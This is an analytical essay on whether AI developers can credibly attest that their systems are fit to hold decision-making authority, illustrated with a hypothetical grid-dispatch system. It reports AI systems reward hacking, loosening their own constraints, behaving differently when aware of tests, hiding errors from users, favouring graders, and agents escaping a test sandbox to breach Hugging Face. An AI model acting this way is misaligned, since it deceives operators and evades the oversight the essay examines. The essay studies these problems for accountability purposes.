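# Can AI developers vouch that their own systems are fit to hold authority?

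## What a developer claims when it vouches for an AI system

An attestation is a signed statement in which an identifiable person or company declares that a claim is true, so that others can rely on it. Doctors attest to causes of death, and chief executives attest to their companies' accounts. An attestation about the signer's own product or conduct is a self-attestation.

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier developers, already publish statements about the safety of their models. Most of these statements concern severe harm that a model might help a criminal cause, or might cause itself if it escaped human control. When a bank, a ministry or a power company wants an AI system to make decisions that bind other people, someone has to answer a different question: whether the system is fit for authority, meaning competent, trustworthy,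 secure and correctable enough to make that kind of decision. The developer knows the system better than anyone else, but it also gains the most if others trust it. How far others should rely on its judgment depends first on what it is claiming.

### The parts of an attestation

Every attestation has five parts: a speaker whom others can find afterwards, a claim definite enough to be true or false, evidence the speaker relies on, an addressee who may act on the claim, and a consequence if the claim is false. A statement that lacks one of these can still reassure people, but it gives them less to rely on. For example, nobody can show that a company's statement "our system is trustworthy" is false, because nothing in particular would make it false. The compliance statement in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, had all five parts. A senior officer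 was to sign it, describe the checks behind it and send it to the Attorney General, who could sue over violations.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines attestation as the issue of a statement that something meets "specified requirements". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, so in this usage one can attest that a product meets stated requirements, but not that it is good. A note to the definition adds that such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. Any legal consequence has to come from a contract or a statute.

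Disclosure is one of several statements and acts close to attestation. A developer that makes a disclosure gives facts and leaves the conclusion to the reader. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the report published with the model) that the model was likelier than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI vouches for nothing in that passage, which a reader may take as a reason to avoid the model or to check its reports.

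A product warranty is a promise about what the seller will do if the product falls short. A battery maker that warrants its cells for ten years and replaces those that fail has said nothing false when some fail in year six, and it may well have expected this.

In third-party certification, an outside body decides whether a system meets a standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The developer submits the agent with a written case that it acts at a given level of independence and no higher. An outside body then runs its own private tests and issues a certificate only if the agent passes. A consultant controlled by the developer would not qualify, because ISO/IEC definitions treat that consultant's work as first-party. Standards writers reserve the word "certification" for outsiders,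 and the entry for *first-party attestation* in Electropedia, a standards dictionary, deprecates the term "self-certification". Lawyers and manufacturers still use that term, and their broader sense of certification, a formal finding by the maker, a third party or the state that something meets a standard, is more useful for comparing industries.

Finally, authorization is the decision to give a system authority, and decisions are neither true nor false. A grid operator's board authorizes a system when it votes to let the system issue switching orders. The board may do so without any attestation, or refuse despite an excellent one.

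### Where developers already vouch

System cards contain verdicts as well as test results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, poses "very low alignment risk", meaning little risk that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties of that kind. Developers also publish frontier AI frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and phrases like "may consider" often left outsiders unable to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The closest thing to a reasoned attestation is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments*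 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For frontier models, the argument is usually that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would hold even if it had that ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt the harm.

A developer can break such a verdict into specific claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight in its case on misalignment in high-stakes settings and grades most of them by likelihood. It rates severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and judges that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment existed. This is better than a single adjective because a critic can dispute one claim without disputing the rest. The grades may still be wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's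 system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that in places the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence it can actually give", though the critique does not allege that the model is unsafe.

Each of these documents vouches for a model in general or claims that it won't cause a disaster. To vouch that a system is fit to hold authority, a developer would also have to specify which decisions the system would have power over, and how much.

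### Four degrees of authority

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. A developer vouching for an AI system needs only four levels, based mainly on when a person can still stop the system: it gives advice, acts only with approval, makes decisions that someone can override, or makes decisions that nobody can override in time.

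An electricity shortage is a good case for examining these claims, because somebody has to lose out quickly. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second, and in North America a frequency of 60 hertz shows that they do. ERCOT (2021), which runs most of the Texas grid, described what it does as reserves shrink. It first calls on customers who are paid to cut their use, and transmission companies lower the voltage. If reserves fall below 1,000 megawatts and are not expected to recover within 30 minutes, or if the frequency will not hold, ERCOT tells those companies to cut customers off. Suppose an AI system is involved in that last step.

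As an adviser, the system ranks the circuits and estimates the effect of cutting each one, and the dispatcher, the licensed operator in the control room, writes the order. Formally, the dispatcher still holds the authority. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems, doubt that advice is enough, since a person must digest every output and act on it within a fifteen-minute cycle. A dispatcher without time to check the system's advice will tend to copy it, and the system then decides without anyone having authorized it to.

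Under approval, the system drafts the complete order and nothing happens until the dispatcher agrees. Zhang and colleagues put the rolling adjustment of power plants during the day at this level, because people have minutes to think and the next cycle can partly correct an error. But the dispatcher now approves orders instead of writing them, and Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approval from turning into "meaningless rubber stamping".

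With an override, the system cuts circuits on its own and the dispatcher can cancel. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, treat the distinction between approval and override as crucial, because approval is part of the decision and an override comes after it. The value of an override then depends on how many minutes the dispatcher has to use it. On 15 February 2021, with power plants failing across Texas, the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, S&P Global (2021) reported, more generators would have tripped off, risking a shutdown of the whole system. A dispatcher who needed three minutes to notice that the system was cutting too little would have had six left to correct it. If the system was cutting off the wrong people, they would have lost power before the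 dispatcher could cancel.

Some grid decisions must be made faster than people can act, and machines already make them. *Managing UFLS Obligations Service Critical Loads during Energy Emergency* (2022), from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, concerns relays that disconnect customers automatically when frequency drops. Operators try to leave those circuits out of their plans for manual cuts, so that the relays still have something to disconnect if the manual cuts fall short. A relay's trustworthiness is not in question, because it does one thing at one setting and engineers can test all of it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI agent is not fixed in this way, because what it does depends on what it has just read, what it remembers and which tools it has. They would keep agents off the millisecond controls entirely. Sharma and Pursiainen, however,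 accept full automation where people are physically too slow, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safe operation.

Operators can lose the ability to override a system for reasons other than its speed. A signed commitment to supply reserve power binds the grid however long the system took to make it. Staff who never step in also lose the skill to do so, and the agent's performance figures would not show this. Zhang and colleagues therefore want regular drills in which the operator withdraws the agent and measures whether the people on duty can take over in time.

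How much authority an AI system holds depends on the arrangement around the model. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose how independently an agent acts whatever its abilities, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates an agent's permission to take part in an action from its freedom to act alone. The same software could be set up to rank circuits for a dispatcher or to cut them without being asked. A developer's claim that the software is fit to hold authority is therefore incomplete unless it states how much.

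### What "fit" breaks down into

A developer that says "this system is fit to hold authority over X" is making several claims, which need different kinds of support. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The developer's statement needs both, and it also includes value judgements that neither can establish.

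The most familiar claim is that the system is competent in its domain. A developer can replay past power shortages, let the system choose the cuts, and compare its choices with those of licensed dispatchers. This is real evidence of competence, but it shows less about how the system would handle an unusually severe shortage. Before February 2021, a test set of Texan emergencies would have included February 2011, when the grid lost 14,702 megawatts of generation. In February 2021 the loss reached 52,277 megawatts at one point. Zhang and colleagues write that "Autonomy is earned under normal conditions but must be redeemed under rare ones." They would accept only evidence from rare conditions as grounds for giving an agent more independence, however many uneventful hours it had run. Simulation can supply some of that evidence, but only for the rare conditions that somebody has thought to simulate.

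A developer may also make claims about a system's propensities, the ways it tends to behave, such as reporting honestly and staying within its instructions. Testers can count these as well. In late 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ran from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A dispatch system with that habit might meet its target for outage hours by logging an outage as maintenance. Zhang and colleagues describe another form of overreach. When a dispatch problem has no solution within its limits, an agent may loosen one of the limits and solve the altered problem. It has then used authority that nobody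 gave it, and this is hard to detect because later checks use the altered problem as their baseline.

Using such counts to predict how a system will behave on the job requires a further inference, which evaluation awareness makes less reliable. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that this "may be more prevalent than we believe".

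Security is whether an attacker can steer the system, and correctability is whether its operator can stop it, take over and undo what it did. The same tracker measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Drills of the kind that Zhang and colleagues propose would measure correctability, including how many minutes the operator needs. These tests cover only known attacks and rehearsed takeovers, so the claim that nobody will find a better attack is an extrapolation.

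The developer also claims persistence, meaning that all of this will still hold once the system has power. This is hard to vouch for, partly because the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent outsiders to check developers' claims with access to confidential material, and warns that a sound conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". The situation changes too, as staff come to depend on the system and stop correcting conduct they would have corrected during the trial. To observe how a system behaves when nobody can override it, a developer must first put it in that position. A simulation comes close, but a model that can tell the simulation from the real grid may behave differently in each.

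Judges, too, are appointed without first being tested in office, which is why their rulings can be appealed. But whoever appoints a judge can draw on long experience of how people with similar records behave in office. There is hardly any such experience with AI systems that hold authority, and the next version of a system may differ from the last.

The last part of the claim is a judgement that all this is enough and that the system serves the right goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no "unacceptable risk", so the answer depends on who decides what is acceptable. Developers have mostly not said what they would accept. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got less than 25 per cent for defining the risk they would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. In *Fable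 and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes Anthropic's decisions about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold as "a function of vibes", but grants that they are mostly good.

The choice of goals is even harder to vouch for. Everyone agrees that hospitals should keep their power, but whether to cut power to a smelter before a suburb, or to the same district twice in one night, is a question of fairness. Knowing the system better than anyone else doesn't help the developer answer it.

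### A sample statement

Put together, an attestation for the override degree might run as follows. The company, the system and the figures are invented.

> As chief technology officer of the company that built the Dispatch 3 system, I state to the grid operator and its regulator that Dispatch 3, with the tools and settings in Annex A, is fit to decide which circuits lose power in a declared shortage, so long as a licensed dispatcher can cancel each of its orders. In simulations of the 60 shortages in Annex B, it brought frequency back above 59.4 hertz within nine minutes every time. It departed from its instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 test runs and reported each departure. Outside testers who planted false instructions in its data changed its orders in fewer than one in 100 attempts. In all 20 drills, dispatchers took back control within two minutes. It will perform as well in real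 shortages, including kinds not in Annex B, for as long as it holds this authority. The remaining risk is acceptable, and the order in which it cuts customers off is fair. My staff ran the tests, and I have read the results in Annex C. This statement lapses if anyone changes the model, its tools or its settings. If I knew or should have known that any part of it was false, my company will pay the penalty in Annex D.

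A test could refute a good deal of this, though not the parts on which a worried citizen would most want an answer.

| Claim | What would refute it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency recovered in all 60 simulations | A rerun in which it did not | Measurable now |
| Fewer than one departure in 1,000 runs, each reported | A higher rate, or one unreported departure | Measurable now |
| Planted instructions worked in fewer than one in 100 attempts | A repeat of the same attacks with a higher success rate | Measurable now |
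| Dispatchers took over within two minutes | Drill records that show a slower takeover | Measurable now |
| Equal performance in real and unfamiliar shortages | A bad enough real shortage, after authorization | Extrapolation |
| No change while the system holds authority | Later conduct only | Extrapolation |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No test; others can only disagree | Value judgement |
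| The order of cuts is fair | No test; figures on who lost power would inform the argument | Value judgement |

Even the measurable claims are easier to refute than to rely on. One failed simulation would disprove the first, but 60 successes give it only limited support. If the system failed in a share *p* of such shortages, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.049. Sixty clean runs are therefore compatible with failure in roughly one shortage out of twenty, and this generously assumes that the next shortage will resemble those in Annex B.

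The signer can make more modest extrapolations. The lapse clause limits them somewhat. It follows Feng and colleagues, whose proposed certificates become invalid when the agent's tools or surroundings change. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds. An expiry date would limit the extrapolations further. The signer can also avoid the value judgements if someone else makes them first. If the regulator set a tolerable failure rate and an order of priority among customers, the developer could attest that the system met them, which is what attestation means in ISO/IEC vocabulary. The regulator would then be responsible for the rate and the order, but so far no regulator has written such a standard for an AI system that holds authority.

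No AI law yet requires a developer to make such a statement. Frontier developers' current duties concern catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, and the European Union's rules for the largest general-purpose models both rely on frameworks for such risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the "catastrophic" risks in the first and the "systemic" risks in the second. Another part of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing fitness by classing AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, the Act requires robustness, documentation, incident reports and a design that lets people oversee the system, but does not prohibit fully automated operation. A dispatch system could cut off the same poor district in every shortage and stay far below any threshold for catastrophe, and its developer would never have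 had to state that it was fit to make that choice.

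## What developers know and do not know about their own systems

The officer who signs the Dispatch 3 statement has seen logs, early versions and failed tests that the grid operator never will. This is the main reason to care what the officer thinks, and it supports a simple argument for self-attestation:

1. The developer has more information about its system than anyone else.
2. Whoever has the most information gives the most reliable verdict.
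3. The developer's verdict is therefore the most reliable one available.

People reason this way about mechanics and surgeons, usually with good results. The argument also depends on the developer reporting what it believes, which commercial pressure may prevent. Even an honest developer that wanted only the right answer could be wrong, so the first question is how much such a developer would know.

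### What only the developer holds

A developer has the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. It also has the training data and logs of what the model did in training and which behavior earned a reward. It keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and often a version it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also has records of how its own staff use the model, sometimes long before the public can.

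Any of these could reveal something about Dispatch 3 that the finished product would not. The logs might show that training rewarded the system for ending shortages quickly, but never for reporting that it couldn't end one. Comparing checkpoints might show when it started cutting off the same district first. Records of internal use would show how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

Outsiders usually see much less. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, most evaluators had only "black-box" access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer can. They rarely or never received the training data, the model's internals or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Early access seldom began more than a few weeks before launch. Providers with overloaded servers sometimes switched evaluators to a weaker version of the model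 without telling them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators still got "days rather than weeks" and often could not verify what companies told them about the models. The same paper suggests that access to a model's internals might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. A decision to let Dispatch 3 cut off customers would be such a case.

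Developers have given a few outside organisations more access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk assessment in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

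By the autumn of 2026, two companies had begun to bring evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Its other evaluators have more limited access and publication rights.

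OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations with which it signed agreements in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and may see selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. In an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without OpenAI's approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to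 other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So even an embedded team depends on the developer's word for some of what it publishes.

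Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion article, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector.

The developer therefore has the most information about most frontier models, with two exceptions. First, a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of this advantage. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested with no company involvement. The second exception is knowledge of the place where the system will work. Dispatch 3's developer knows the model best, but the grid operator knows which circuits feed a hospital, which sensors give bad readings and which dispatchers will be on shift. Judging whether a system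 is fit to hold authority requires both kinds of knowledge.

### Knowing more and knowing enough

Knowing more than anyone else about a subject makes a person's judgment reliable only if the information is relevant to the question and the person can interpret it. A meteorologist knows more than anyone else about the weather six months from now, but still can't say whether it will rain on a particular day. When developers judge their own AI systems, they may lack relevant information or be unable to interpret what they have.

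Model weights are the clearest example of information that developers have but struggle to interpret. OpenAI has every weight of its models, and if a dispatch system were disposed to mislead its operators, that disposition would be somewhere in the weights. But nobody can read it off them the way an engineer reads a wiring diagram. OpenAI has gone outside for help to Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Goodfire's job is to analyse model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

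Test results are easier to read, but they are hard to interpret because models may recognise that they are being tested. In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the task. They taught the models written rules against such conduct, trained them to reason about the rules before acting, and then ran 26 kinds of test that the training had not included. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

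A developer could put that result into an attestation. However, the models' chains of thought also referred to being tested more often after the training. The researchers then varied how aware the models were of the test, and the models acted covertly less often when they were more aware and more often when they were less aware. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. They had the weights, the training logs and the chains of thought, and still couldn't determine how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Their only advantage over an outsider with the same published figure was that they knew about this doubt.

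Later joint work is consistent with this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as training by reward progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of their graders, meaning whatever scores them during training, over what users tell them and what OpenAI's leaders say they want. If Dispatch 3 had learned to please its grader, it would do well in every simulation that resembled its training. The developer's figures would be accurate, but they would measure how well the system had learned what the grader liked, which may or may not be what the grid needs.

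One way around the problem is to read a model's reasoning and look for signs of bad intent. This works only if the reasoning stays legible and honest. OpenAI does not treat this as settled, since one of the four claims Apollo will assess is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's "existing tests and monitors may have missed". The fourth organisation, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI knows more about its models than any of these groups, but it evidently doubts that its own knowledge is enough.

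None of this affects the simplest claims, such as the drill results in the Dispatch 3 statement. Nobody else is likely to have better evidence for those than the developer. The developer's advantage is smaller on claims about why the system behaved as it did, and smaller still on claims about how it will behave once it has power.

### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products because it expected the models to stay in an isolated test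 area.

OpenAI did not find this out by itself. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed events from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so discovered that its agents were behind the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company, OpenAI became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it. The accounts differ on how much OpenAI had worked out beforehand, but in both, the decisive information came from Hugging Face. Hugging Face also had its own records of the attack, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents (Fortune, 2026).

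An internal team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem much earlier. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone reported, from OpenAI's own account of the incident, that the models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May and that the team noticed. OpenAI conceded in that account that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know the significance of what staff had noticed in May. OpenAI also admitted, in the words of NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that it "did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers deemed important".

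These are different failures, and each affects how far a signed attestation can be trusted. Where OpenAI did not monitor, nobody had the information. In May, an internal team had information that the company's leaders lacked. An attestation is signed by one officer, who knows only what others pass on. The claim that a developer knows its system best refers to the combined knowledge of thousands of people and their files, and no one person can vouch for all of it without some procedure for gathering it.

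Developers can also have information in their training logs that they have not examined. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviours that contributed to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one of OpenAI's own training runs, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI made the connection after the attack prompted it to investigate.

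OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behaviour. If so, the incident is poor evidence of how those products behave, and a developer attesting to a finished product could fairly say that it had never run the product without its guardrails. But the defence leaves doubt about how well OpenAI knows its own systems, because it had wrongly judged that isolation would be enough for models without those guardrails.

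Outsiders with ordinary access would have known even less, so the incident is also no reason to prefer their word. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. OpenAI also limited the outside investigation by asking METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages on that week, but the signs that staff had noticed in May fell outside it.

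One incident at OpenAI, which became famous because it was serious, cannot show how often developers misjudge their systems. Anthropic and Meta have both found that their own AI systems broke into places they should not have been, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI.

### When the developer's models do the assessing

A frontier model can produce more text in a day than a safety team can read in a year, so developers increasingly have AI models, often their own, read and grade it. This is cheap and thorough, but the verdict then depends on the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question.

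The trouble comes from shared mistakes. Suppose that Dispatch 3 makes a bad decision one time in 20, and that a grader catches 95 per cent of bad decisions. One bad decision in 400 then goes unnoticed:

P(unnoticed error) = P(error) × P(grader misses it, given the error) = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The calculation assumes that the grader is as good at catching Dispatch 3's errors as at catching errors in general. Suppose that the grader is closely related to Dispatch 3 and that both have learned that it is acceptable to log an outage as maintenance. The grader passes every such entry, because it would have made the same one. For errors of this kind, the second factor is 1 instead of 0.05. If all of Dispatch 3's errors are of this kind, the report shows no errors even though one decision in 20 is bad, and grading more decisions would not reveal the problem.

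A grader might also conceal faults. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes OpenAI's earlier finding that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This doesn't show that such a model would hide a related model's faults when grading it, but it makes it risky to assume that a grader from the same family will report everything it finds.

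In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, and noted that it had relied on its own models for the ratings. Those models might overstate what Claude contributed or miss contributions that a human colleague would credit, and it is hard to tell from the figure alone which is more likely. Because Anthropic disclosed the method, readers can discount the result, but they cannot work out by how much.

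A developer can rely less on its own model's grades by having people regrade a random sample, which gives an estimate of the model's error rate, and by using another company's model as a second grader. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. Two companies' models may share some mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text, but they are less likely to share mistakes that come from one company's training methods. An attestation would need to state at least which results a model graded, whose model it was, and how often people who checked its grades agreed with them.

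### Who finds the faults

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that much of the evidence against developers comes from developers. OpenAI published the finding about GPT-5.6 Sol and described the signals it had missed in a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident. It shared the work on evaluation awareness with Apollo. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents. Defenders can argue that a company that finds and publishes most of the faults in its systems is a better judge of them than its critics allow.

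Developers find out a great deal about their own systems. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rare count, though no court has yet tested the allegations. The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control over agents in tests, a figure that OpenAI itself gave to the state. California said this was more than outside researchers had independently discovered and more than OpenAI had disclosed to the public. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state.

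The comparison with outsiders also depends on access. When the British and American government institutes that test AI received models before release, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed, Brundage and colleagues report. Evaluators who get a few days with a finished model will find fewer faults than the staff who trained it, but that is little evidence of how many they would find with the same access.

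Even a complete list of the faults a developer has found does not show how many it has missed, but comparing it with a second, independent list can help estimate the number. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. Suppose a developer lists 60 faults and an outside team, searching independently, finds 20. If 15 of those 20 are already on the developer's list, the developer has probably found about three-quarters of the faults that such searches can find, which would make the total about 80. If only five are on the list, the developer has probably found about a quarter, and the total is about 240.

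The estimate tends to overstate the share of faults that the developer knows about. Easy faults turn up on both lists, which makes the overlap look large, and faults that neither side can detect don't enter the calculation. The estimate also requires the outside team to choose where to look, and someone to compare its findings with the developer's full list of faults, including unpublished ones. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly meets these requirements, since METR sets its own priorities within the training run it examines.

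A grid operator could ask for both lists before it authorizes Dispatch 3. If it has only the developer's list, it may reasonably trust the developer's verdict over anyone else's and still decline to give the system control of the circuits, because even the best available verdict may not be good enough for that decision.

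## How commercial and race incentives bear on what developers say

The company that built Dispatch 3 earns money only if a grid operator adopts it. The officer who signs the attestation probably owns shares in the company, and may know that a rival is offering the operator a similar system. This gives the officer reasons to sign whether or not the attestation is true, though it doesn't make the attestation false.

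### Lying, selecting and leaning

An officer with a stake in the answer can lie, choose what to test and publish, or settle doubtful points in the company's favour.

A developer would be lying if it read logs in which Dispatch 3 hid some departures from its instructions and then signed a statement that the system had reported them all. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer knowingly publishing a false test result or verdict about a model. The closest cases are broken commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A broken promise is a lie only if the company never meant to keep it, and nobody has shown that of xAI. Outsiders seldom see the records that would expose a lie, so the lack of cases is only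 weak evidence that developers don't lie. But lying about the logs is risky, because many employees see them.

Selection is safer for the company because every published sentence can be true. Suppose that Dispatch 3 really fails in 5 per cent of shortages. A set of 60 simulations would then come out clean about 4.6 per cent of the time. If the developer runs 20 independent sets and publishes only the best one, the chance of having a clean set to publish is much higher:

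1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁰ ≈ 0.61

The developer could then truthfully report 60 recoveries out of 60, and the operator would learn very little from it.

xAI's framework is a documented case of a company leaving something out. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds and the final version, of August 2025, did not. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The sequence shows what xAI removed, though not why.

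Developers also influence their results by deciding how hard to test. A model shows its full ability only if the testers draw it out, for example by letting it reason step by step or by counting the best of many attempts. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). Nothing suggests this was deliberate. But weak tests underestimate dangerous abilities, which suits the developer, so a company in a hurry has little reason to notice the weakness.

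Borderline judgements are even harder to police. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require an extra written case for safety once a model could automate a certain level of AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, while conceding that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. For biological weapons, Anthropic says that it was more cautious and applied stricter safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The decision on AI research suited Anthropic, but it may have been correct, and there is no proof that the company's interests decided it.

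Small biases compound when a conclusion depends on many judgements. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five uncertain figures, and the assessor sets each one 20 per cent below the middle of its reasonable range. The estimate will be about a third (0.8⁵) of what the middle values would give. A reviewer who checked the five choices one at a time might object to none of them, and the assessor might sincerely believe the result.

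### A model of the race

Competition adds to these pressures, because a company that takes its time may lose its place to a faster one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this.

There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as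 bad as a disaster).

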